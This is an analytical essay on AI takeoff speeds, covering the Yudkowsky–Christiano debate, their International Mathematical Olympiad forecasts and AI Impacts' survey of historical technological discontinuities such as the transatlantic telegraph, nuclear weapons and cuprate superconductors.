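Multiplying many probabilities tends to give a low result. Ten conditions with a 60% chance each give about 0.6%. The method is valid if every condition is necessary and each estimate fully accounts for the earlier conditions having been met. But robots and chip factories might be much easier to build once the software problem is solved, and it is hard to allow for such effects in ten successive estimates. The result is also only the chance of general AI arriving by a deadline, so someone could accept it and still expect general AI to arrive in a jump in 2060.

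### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano is that gradual research can still produce sudden jumps in results. He grants that some part of any process will look continuous. For example, an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, and the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer. But none of those prototypes flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed.

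Yudkowsky applies this to Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky suggests that mediocre self-improvement might similarly come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement.

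Christiano replies that AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are. He guesses that AI systems would then take about a year to become twice as useful. He sees no reason why they should overtake humans only once they can double their ability in ten seconds. The reactor comparison leaves out the human researchers. A reactor below the critical point produces almost nothing, but human researchers already keep AI research going, and AI adds to their work before it can replace them. A sudden change is still possible if AI contributes very little until it can do the whole job alone.

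A separate problem is that people may find the measure that shows a smooth trend only afterwards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Historians could later draw a regular curve through both years, but nobody could have used it at the time to predict the change.

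Christiano proposes naming measures of progress in advance. He suggests tracking how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how the quality of AI output changes when resources stay the same. For Go, he would track how a program's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rises with time or research spending. Yudkowsky thinks these measures might be interesting but doubts that they capture anything important, and he asks what could go on the vertical axis of a graph of "actual AI progress". Naming a measure early prevents people from choosing it to fit the result, but the measure may still not reveal when AI becomes dangerous.

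Yudkowsky also complains that *Takeoff speeds* treats smoothness as the default and then checks whether each argument for a jump is conclusive. He says someone could write the reverse essay, with jumps as the default. Christiano answers that if prototypes can go straight from useless to world-ending, some should also go straight from useless to earning $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky expects regulation to prevent most such products. Flawless machine translation, for example, might come years before general AI without raising world output much, because language is only one of the barriers to trade and migration. Christiano doubts that every country would block AI from improving factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips.

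Christiano guesses that AlphaFold 2, one of Yudkowsky's precedents, had fairly little economic value. He says he would be surprised only by a project worth far more than it cost. An advance that astonishes specialists can therefore count for little by his measure.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question whose answer they would soon know. Yudkowsky named several things that seemed more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as a company spending $10 trillion on training one AI model, but these were too far off to be much use. The best question they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school pupils try to solve six very hard problems and about 8% of them win gold.

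In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as usually the sixth. He had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He later explained the change in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market based on the forecasts. He had seen no new progress in AI that week, so the revision was "not really about AI forecasting". Shortly before the 2025 contest, the market's estimate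 for gold was 45%.

In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind system had succeeded, solving five of the six problems and earning 35 of 42 points. The Olympiad's president confirmed the result, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini achieves gold medal at Math Olympiad* (2025). An OpenAI model solved the same five problems and earned the same score (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Both systems failed the sixth problem, so neither achieved the outcome to which Christiano had given only a 4% chance. The prediction market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a commenter on his original post.

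Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, which Christiano scored in advance as one "bit" of credit. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

Taken at face value, one bit means that an observer who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A reader of the post thought this far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update much less. Both had also thought gold unlikely, so mathematical AI advanced faster than either expected.

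It is much weaker evidence about jumps. Christiano had warned in 2022 that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in AI that proves theorems, so even a sudden success would not contradict his claim about crowded fields. The threshold for gold also varies. In three of the ten years that Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* examined, four complete solutions were enough, while the other years required five. An AI could therefore win or miss gold partly because of which problems the organisers chose.

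Christiano said in advance that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would suggest that engineering effort mattered more, and the steady scaling of models less, than he had thought. He said it might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But gold came after an intermediate step of the kind he expects. In 2024, Google's combination of two mathematical systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points, enough for silver.

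## How often technologies have jumped

Yudkowsky and Christiano both appeal to precedents, but a few famous cases cannot show how common jumps are. The largest attempt to count them is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from cotton gins to particle accelerators. (Grace's 2020 summary gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

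### How the survey worked

The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt steps. For each suggestion they took up, they looked for measures that people might care about and that had usable data. According to AI Impacts, a suggestion that fishing hooks had suddenly become stronger might lead them to look for data on strength, cost, or the number of fish caught per hook. They never started or never finished work on about fifty of the suggestions.

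Some of the data came from existing datasets, and the team assembled the rest from secondary sources. If a source gave a range, they used the lowest figure. If they knew only that progress had happened between two dates, they used the later date. They tested a record for a jump only if they had at least two earlier records to compare it with. They switched to a faster trend only after two jumps in a row.

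This procedure produced 88 jumps of ten years or more, including 39 of at least a century. A researcher then judged whether each one was a clear break from an established trend, and classed 20 as robust, including 14 of at least a century. Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but it was not classed as robust because there were too few earlier crossings to establish a trend.

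A single event can cause jumps in several trends, so Grace also counts events. Ten events caused robust jumps of over a hundred years, and five caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, and often more than a hundred, but the trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

### The ten large jumps

The sizes in the table are AI Impacts' estimates, in years of earlier progress.

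| Event | Date | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
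| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

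These ten events account for all 14 large robust jumps. The pyramid set a record on three overlapping measures of height, the Great Eastern on two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight on two measures of speed. Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the list is less varied than it looks.

### What the rates mean

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump during the period examined. These periods ranged from two years of image-recognition contests to thousands of years of building, so the 32% is not the chance of a jump in any particular decade.

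AI Impacts estimated the yearly chance of a large robust jump by dividing the number of such jumps in each trend by the number of years examined. The average over all trends was about 0.1% a year, which gives roughly a 1% chance of a jump in a decade and 3% in thirty years. Among trends with at least one large robust jump, the rate was 0.2% a year. AI Impacts also pooled all years of all trends and got about 0.02% a year, but long early periods with poor data greatly lower that figure.

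Although large jumps were rare, they accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend, and for 38% in trends that had at least one. A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose that a measure improves steadily for $N$ years and also makes one jump worth $J$ years of that progress. The jump's share of the total is then

$$\frac{J}{N+J}$$

If a 200-year-old trend includes one jump worth 100 years of progress at the usual rate, that jump accounts for a third of all the progress, though it happened in a single year. If one trend in three has a jump like this and the others have none, jumps account for about 11% of progress on average but occur at a rate of less than 0.2% a year per trend.

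The yearly rate is a good starting point for estimating whether a technology will make a large jump in the next ten years. For the chance that AI will reach general AI during a jump, the share of progress made in jumps is a better starting point, because general AI is a level of ability and a jump passes many levels at once. Grace puts the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust jump at around 14%.

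### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Several inventions that people often describe as revolutionary did not cause a robust jump on any measure that AI Impacts tried.

- **The printing press.** The number of books produced per century was more than a hundred years ahead of its trend after the press appeared, but the record is noisy, and jumps in nearby centuries were almost as large. The real price of books fell sharply, though it had apparently fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The clearest effect was on the growth rate. Book production had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43.
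- **Penicillin.** The researchers looked at syphilis, one of the drug's main uses. Deaths in the United States fell steeply, but the fastest fall came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. A tentative reading of the medical literature suggested that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug, which people had already called a "magic bullet". It was much less unpleasant to take, but the researchers found no good data on that.
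- **Whitney's cotton gin.** It was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. The data are too noisy for this to count as robust. American cotton production was already growing very fast before the gin and continued at the same pace, and other methods remained in use for at least sixty years.

These findings depend on the measures chosen; penicillin, for example, might have caused a jump in the treatment of another disease. Still, the findings show that an invention's reputation is a poor guide to whether progress jumped.

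### Where jumps were most common

AI Impacts sorted its measures by what they describe. A *feature* is a desirable property that is not the technology's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A *performance* measure is close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. AI Impacts also separated measures of products from technical measures, which concern basic physical quantities such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.

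| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years per trend | Share of trends with a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

The table includes jumps that were not robust. Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. This pattern matters for AI because general ability is closer to performance than to a single feature. However, there are only six performance measures, and even if nearly 40% of all such measures had a large jump, a sample of six would contain none about one time in twenty.

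Jumps also tended to come with changes in the growth rate. Grace found relatively sharp changes of growth rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace concludes that a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

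Some of these jumps may result from the way they are measured. If progress becomes 14 times faster, as it did for superconductors, one year brings as much progress as 14 years did before. If the first record after the change comes a year later, it will look like a 13-year jump even if the technology improved smoothly throughout. This could explain some of the smaller jumps, but not the 1987 superconductor, which raised the record from 35 to 93 kelvin within about a year.

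Fast progress did not always last. The Egyptians raised the height record for structures from 13 to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### How far to trust the survey

The most serious problem is that the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so they probably found more than they would have in a random sample. AI Impacts suggests treating its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Some of the trends covered only a short period, though, and may have had jumps at other times.

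The early data are also thin. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the record for the tallest structure took seven thousand years to rise from five to thirteen metres, and Grace is unsure about the thirteen-metre figure because that building supported a temple that looks about as tall as the building itself. When past progress is this slow, even a small improvement can equal centuries of progress at the earlier rate. The Washington Monument was only about nine metres taller than Lincoln Cathedral had been, but it counts as a jump of over a hundred years, although not a robust one.

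The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend in British warship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one extends that trend as a hyperbola. AI Impacts used British warships because it had no long record of the world's largest ships. The world record can never be below the warship record, and three years before the Great Eastern it was only about 4% higher, so it cannot have been rising much faster.

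Its lead over the hyperbola is nevertheless small because of the shape of the curve. In the simplest version, size at time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{C}{t_0 - t}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $t_0$ is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. A ship $k$ times larger than the curve predicts for its date is ahead by

$$(t_0 - t)\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

years. However large $k$ is, the lead can never exceed $t_0 - t$, the time remaining until the curve becomes infinite. For the warships that date was in the late 1860s, only about a decade after the Great Eastern, so no ship could have been much further ahead.

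The hyperbola also removes every jump from the warship trends, which otherwise have at least 17. Without those jumps, product features would still average about 3.5 per trend, five times as many as the other measures. If the Great Eastern also no longer counts as a large jump, the share of trends with a large robust jump falls from 32% to 26%. But the hyperbola was no better as a forecast. It implied that ships would become infinitely large, and according to Grace it apparently took forty years for anyone to build one larger than the Great Eastern.

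Smaller errors are easy to find. Grace writes that the altitude record before the Paris Gun was around one mile, but AI Impacts' table includes a balloon that reached 7,280 metres, or four and a half miles, in 1803. She puts average annual growth in light intensity after 1943 at 90%, whereas *Historic trends in technological progress*, a collection of AI Impacts' results, gives 190%. Grace expects many details to need correcting but would be surprised if the list of large robust events gained or lost more than three entries. AI Impacts last updated the survey in March 2021, and the totals stayed the same.

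### A sample of fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by looking at 50 technologies he considered roughly random. He estimated that between 8% and 24% of them had a "big" jump, and that technologies that ever have one have about a 1% chance of it each year.

Sempere's sample is less biased, but his judgements are much rougher. His *Added techprior database* (2020) has one row for each technology, with links to its history on Wikipedia and a short opinion on whether it jumped. For aviation, he recorded a big jump with the Wright brothers. AI Impacts' record of airspeeds could not have shown that jump because it begins with the Wright brothers' first flights. Its only jump of more than ten years' progress is in 1956.

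Eight of the technologies overlap with areas that AI Impacts measured. Sempere marked seven of them as plausibly having a big jump, while AI Impacts found jumps in three, all large and robust. If the same proportion held for all twelve technologies behind his upper estimate, about five of the 50, or 10%, would have had a large robust jump.

### Progress in algorithms

Software may be a closer comparison for AI than ships or bridges. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied algorithms, the step-by-step methods computers use to solve problems. They chose 11 areas of computer science that leading universities teach, and took one textbook from each area for every decade since the 1960s, where one existed. From these 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they compiled 113 families of algorithms, each a group of different methods for the same problem.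 They selected families that textbook authors thought important, rather than looking for ones that might have jumped.

They measured how the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, $n$. If a method needs about $n^2$ steps, doubling the size of the problem makes it four times slower. The improvement from an old method to a new one is

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\text{steps the old method needs for size } n}{\text{steps the new method needs for size } n}$$

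One family of algorithms finds the maximum subarray, the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed about $n^3$ steps. Within two years researchers had reduced this to $n^2$ and then to $n\log n$, and in 1982 to $n$, where it has stayed. For a list of a million numbers, the first of these improvements alone made the calculation a million times faster. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, report that computer hardware has improved about 50,000-fold since 1978. At that pace, a millionfold improvement takes about fifty years.

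Progress varied enormously between families. Just under half improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. (This 14% is a share of families and has nothing to do with Grace's figure for the share of progress.) The fastest families were mostly those in which the number of steps had at first grown exponentially, so that even moderately large problems were hopeless until someone found a better method. The comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

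| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The earlier version divided the algorithms into 128 families and found almost the same shares, with 13% in the fastest group, so the results do not seem to depend much on how the families are defined.

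Hardware improved smoothly, but algorithms improved through what Sherry and Thompson call "large, but infrequent improvements". The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Their measure exaggerates this unevenness because it excludes speed-ups that don't change how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. They also include only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. Machine translation and most other uses of neural networks have no exact answer, so the study is only indirect evidence about them. It does show that large improvements are common in at least one kind of software.

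### A base rate for general AI

AI Impacts and Sempere arrive at similar yearly rates. Sempere estimates that 8% to 24% of technologies ever have a big jump, and that those that do have about a 1% chance of one each year, which would give a technology picked at random a chance of roughly 0.1% to 0.2% a year. AI Impacts' figure is 0.1%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the two define large jumps differently.

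Grace's 14% is a reasonable upper figure for the chance that general AI itself arrives in a jump, since it comes from trends chosen for their jumps. Sempere's sample suggests a lower figure. If only 8% of technologies have a large jump, and jumps account for 38% of the progress in those technologies, as in AI Impacts' data, then about 3% of all progress comes in large jumps. A forecaster who knew nothing specific about AI could therefore start anywhere from 3% to 14%. The 5% rate that Rohin Shah used as an illustration falls within this range.

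This estimate applies to jumps worth a century of earlier progress. In a field that moves as fast as AI, even ten years of progress in one step would be a shock. AI Impacts found robust jumps of at least ten years in 42% of its trends and of at least a century in 32%, so a forecaster who cares about the smaller jumps should start with a somewhat higher estimate.

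## What produced the jumps

The base rate of 3% to 14% is for a forecaster who knows nothing specific about AI. If they learn what caused past jumps, they can check whether AI shares those causes and adjust the estimate.

The ten large jumps in AI Impacts' survey had roughly four kinds of cause. The two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile came from technologies that had improved for years until they could cross the Atlantic. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy. The 1987 superconductor belonged to a newly discovered class of materials. The Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge came mostly from someone wanting to build something far more extreme than before.

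### A threshold on a second quality

Until 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular crossing, and the record rose gradually from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 knots in 1909.

Aeroplanes improved much faster, but at first they could not fly far enough to compete for this record. In 1903, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour (about 26 knots), but it flew only a few hundred feet at a time. Grace estimates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The first nonstop aeroplane crossing came in June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber roughly 1,600 miles from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours.

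Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots on their transatlantic flight in 1919, about four times the record for ocean liners. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) estimates that this jump equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' airspeed records show no sudden increase in the speed of aeroplanes that year.

Simple numbers show how two smooth trends can produce a jump like this. Suppose that ships and aeroplanes both start at 25 knots. Ships gain a quarter of a knot a year and aeroplanes gain five knots, while the range of aeroplanes grows from zero by 100 miles a year. The size of the jump then depends on how wide the ocean is:

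| Width of the ocean | Years until aeroplanes can cross | Speed of aeroplanes | Speed of ships | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 miles | 4 | 45 knots | 26 knots | 76 years |
| 800 miles | 8 | 65 knots | 27 knots | 152 years |
| 1,600 miles | 16 | 105 knots | 29 knots | 304 years |

If aeroplanes gain $a$ knots a year, ships gain $s$, and aeroplanes can first cross after $T$ years, the jump in years of ship progress is

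$$\frac{aT - sT}{s} = T\left(\frac{a}{s} - 1\right)$$

With these numbers, every year that passes before aeroplanes can cross adds 19 years to the jump. If aeroplanes could cross from the start, they would pull ahead of ships year by year, as jet-propelled cars pulled ahead of ordinary ones.

In year ten of this example, someone could predict the date and size of the jump by plotting both the speed and the range of aeroplanes, but would have no warning from the record for crossing the ocean alone.

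Intercontinental missiles had to be extremely fast to cross the ocean at all. A ballistic missile has power only for the first part of its flight and then coasts like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest distance it can cover is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

where $v$ is its launch speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. It reaches this distance when launched at 45 degrees, and its speed over the ground is then $v/\sqrt{2}$. To cover 1,600 miles, it has to start at about 9,800 knots, which gives it a ground speed of about 6,900 knots. The Lockheed Constellation, an airliner, had crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots in 1945.

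The Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental missile, the R-7, in August 1957. By Grace's rough calculation, such missiles cut the minimum time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates a jump of about 500 years, although the R-7's speed is uncertain. This uncertainty matters little, because the jump would be less than a hundred years only if the missile's ground speed were below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

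This jump was predictable too. Grace points out that it depended on rockets improving faster than aeroplanes. But anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster could have forecast that the time needed to deliver a weapon would fall abruptly once rockets could reach another continent.

The transatlantic telegraph also had to pass a threshold of distance. Telegraphs already carried messages on land, but a cable across the Atlantic was useless until it reached the other side. In 1865 a ship laid more than a thousand miles of cable before the cable snapped, leaving no working connection. The next year a ship brought a complete cable ashore, and operators seem to have been sending messages within a day.

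These jumps took very different lengths of time to have practical effects. The 1919 flight ended in a crash landing, and mass air travel began only after the Second World War. Air & Space's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* reports that 312,000 passengers crossed by air in 1950. The missile mattered much sooner, because it left a government under attack only minutes to respond.

AI could produce a jump in the same way if it became very good at most parts of a job while one weakness kept it from doing the job alone. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might improve suddenly when these cars become common. AI Impacts doubts that this often causes large jumps, because new methods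 replace old ones all the time and large jumps are rare. People can also use a new technology for part of a job long before it can do the whole job.

Aeroplanes could already fly part of the way across the Atlantic before Alcock and Brown's flight. A few weeks earlier, an aircraft had crossed with stops in more than ten days, and its longest leg covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours. If people can divide a task in this way, they will see a new technology's strengths early. A jump in AI is therefore more likely on tasks that people cannot divide up or supervise, such as running a company without human help. Researchers should also be able to forecast such a jump if they measure the strong and weak skills separately.

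### A new physical effect

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms. Nuclear fission splits the nuclei of atoms, which are held together by far stronger forces. According to figures that AI Impacts collected, TNT stores 4.6 megajoules of energy per kilogram, while uranium can release about 80 million. The list has nothing between compressed hydrogen, the most concentrated chemical source, with 142 megajoules per kilogram, and tritium, the least concentrated nuclear source, with more than 580,000.

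To release this energy in a bomb, one fission has to cause others. When a neutron splits a nucleus, it releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons, some of which escape or are lost in other ways. If a fission produces $\nu$ neutrons on average, and a share $p$ of them cause another fission, the average number of new fissions is

$$k = \nu p$$

The reaction sustains itself only if $k$ is at least one. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, at least 40% must split another nucleus. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface. A larger lump of the same shape has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which $k$ reaches one. A bomb has to go well beyond this point and stay together long enough for the reaction to spread.

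Researchers discovered fission in 1938, and most physicists began to see nuclear weapons as plausible only around 1939. The United States tested one in 1945. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, according to two estimates that AI Impacts cites. About 90% of the money went to factories and producing the material for the bombs. Around half of the total went to enriching uranium by several methods at once.

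Researchers disagree about whether physics or this enormous industrial effort made the change so sudden. AI Impacts argued in 2015 that physics was enough. Even if people had known about fission for centuries and spent a little on it every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons until they could start a chain reaction, and their first ones would have been much more powerful than TNT.

A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. Plutonium from ordinary reactors can start reacting too early and blow the bomb apart before it releases much energy. The United States also developed the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon with a yield of only about ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that the relevant measure is power for a given weight. A quick calculation supports this. The best earlier explosives were about twice as powerful as TNT, so a failed nuclear bomb with a yield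 of 500 tons would have to weigh about 250 tons to be no better than them by weight.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, gives more weight to the circumstances of the project. He argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always poor. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication, and the earliest equipment for purifying penicillin produced too little to keep the first patient alive. The Manhattan Project was different because its engineers needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret, and from extremely scarce materials. He thinks that without these constraints they would probably have first built a test device that was useless as a weapon.

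Physics and industrial effort explain different parts of the jump. A test device with a yield of 20,000 tons of TNT would have been more powerful per kilogram than conventional explosives at any weight below about 10,000 tons, so physics alone can explain the jump in power per kilogram. But it took the industrial effort to make one of the first nuclear devices ever built a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

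The spending is also relevant to Christiano's claim that investors rarely miss a great opportunity. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers the idea that people start projects as soon as they become worthwhile, so no new technology is suddenly a great bargain. The first nuclear weapons cost roughly as much as TNT for the same explosive energy, which appears to fit this idea. But nobody had considered building them earlier and decided to wait, since even physicists generally thought they were impossible until a few years before. Grace adds that delivery costs may have fallen more abruptly, because one aeroplane could now do the work of many.

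The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a jump that changed the world almost at once. The United States used it in war within a month of the first test.

People who compare AI to nuclear technology may have in mind either a single pile of uranium suddenly becoming active or the jump in the power of weapons. Yudkowsky makes the first comparison. Grace points out that the first event has nothing to do with the second, since older explosives also relied on chain reactions. Even if nuclear weapons had become stronger gradually over the seven years after the discovery of fission, they would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year. She attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which in her view has "no obvious analog in AI".

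An equivalent gap in AI would be a range of ability that no working system could have. AI Impacts doubts that such a gap lies just below very powerful general AI, because humans are less capable than that and still function well. This does not rule out a gap elsewhere, such as between today's systems and humans.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that nobody knows how far AI is from a threshold for takeoff. Since human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, it suggests that a model three or four times larger than current ones might be enough. It estimates that models grew about a thousandfold in the four years up to GPT-4, or about five fourfold increases in a row, though OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. The larger models had many new skills, but none of the increases led to a takeoff. A threshold may still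 lie ahead, but there is no special reason in this record to expect it at the next increase.

AI could more plausibly have a counterpart to the industrial side of the Manhattan Project. Korzekwa expects new AI methods to appear first in fairly poor systems, but he warns that a state's multi-billion-dollar effort could make even the first version of an important new method dangerous. This is most likely if the developers work in secret and cannot test the method cheaply first. AI researchers can usually try a new method on a small model, so they have less reason than the bomb's designers had to start at full scale.

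### A discovery that opens a class

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Mercury, the first one discovered, does so at 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C. Between 1911 and 1986, researchers gradually raised the record temperature, but it remained well below 30 kelvin. The leading theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

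Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller turned from the usual metal alloys to oxides containing copper because they thought electrons in such a material might interact more strongly with the surrounding crystal. In 1986 they found a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen that superconducted at about 35 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) measures this as a 26-year jump, but Grace does not class it as robust because earlier progress had been uneven.

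The discovery mattered mainly because it led researchers to try related materials, now known as cuprates. In 1987 one that contained yttrium instead of lanthanum reached 93 kelvin. At the earlier pace of 0.41 kelvin a year, this was a jump of

$$\frac{93 - 35}{0.41} - 1 \approx 140 \text{ years}$$

Another cuprate reached 105 kelvin later that year, and the record was around 125 kelvin by 1988. The record didn't pass 130 kelvin until 1993. Researchers found most of the large improvements within about two years of the first cuprate.

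The 1987 material was the first superconductor that worked above 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. Earlier superconductors needed liquid helium, a far more expensive coolant. Even so, the new material did not transform everyday technology. *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7* (Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues, 2026) still refers to a "renewed interest" in cuprates for the next generation of magnets, and it studies defects that weaken or destroy the material's superconductivity.

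Discoveries in basic science seldom lead to jumps of this size. From a quick look at a list of major scientific advances, Grace estimates about 70 comparable discoveries in the twentieth century. She suspects that far fewer immediately gave people a new ability. In her survey, nuclear fission and the cuprates led to large jumps, but penicillin, which is also on the list, did not.

In AI, the counterpart would be a new kind of network or training method that researchers could quickly improve, as happened when neural translation overtook the phrase-based method. Such a discovery might speed up progress without causing a jump. Korzekwa gives the example of artificial light. Its highest intensity doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but every six months for over 15 years after the invention of the laser. He bases such patterns on his general impression of past technologies, and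 thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong.

A modest technical improvement can also have large practical effects. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was not much better than its rivals. Yet the language models that developers built with it were useful in new ways.

Some researchers, including Byrnes, expect a larger leap because they think intelligence depends on one fairly simple algorithm that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps, so simplicity alone is a weak reason to expect one.

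The cuprates do show how such a discovery can remain hidden. Researchers had little reason, under an accepted theory, to look for superconductors above 30 kelvin. Once they knew where to look, they could test new materials quickly. AI researchers can also run many experiments quickly, but it is harder to tell whether they are overlooking a whole class of methods. Byrnes thinks they are, and his brain-like algorithm would be an example. If AI followed the same course as the cuprates, the first success might look unimpressive and come only a year or so before the large jump.

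### Unusual spending or ambition

The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern to carry passengers to the Far East. A boiler explosion killed six people on its maiden voyage. There was never enough demand for the Far East route, so its owners ran it across the Atlantic, where it could not compete with similar ships and never filled its cargo holds. A rock later tore an 83-foot hole in its hull, and the ship was too large for any dry dock in the United States. The owners lost money for years before selling it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables. Its lead of around 400 years over the trend in ship size reflected its engineer's ambition rather than any need among shipping companies.

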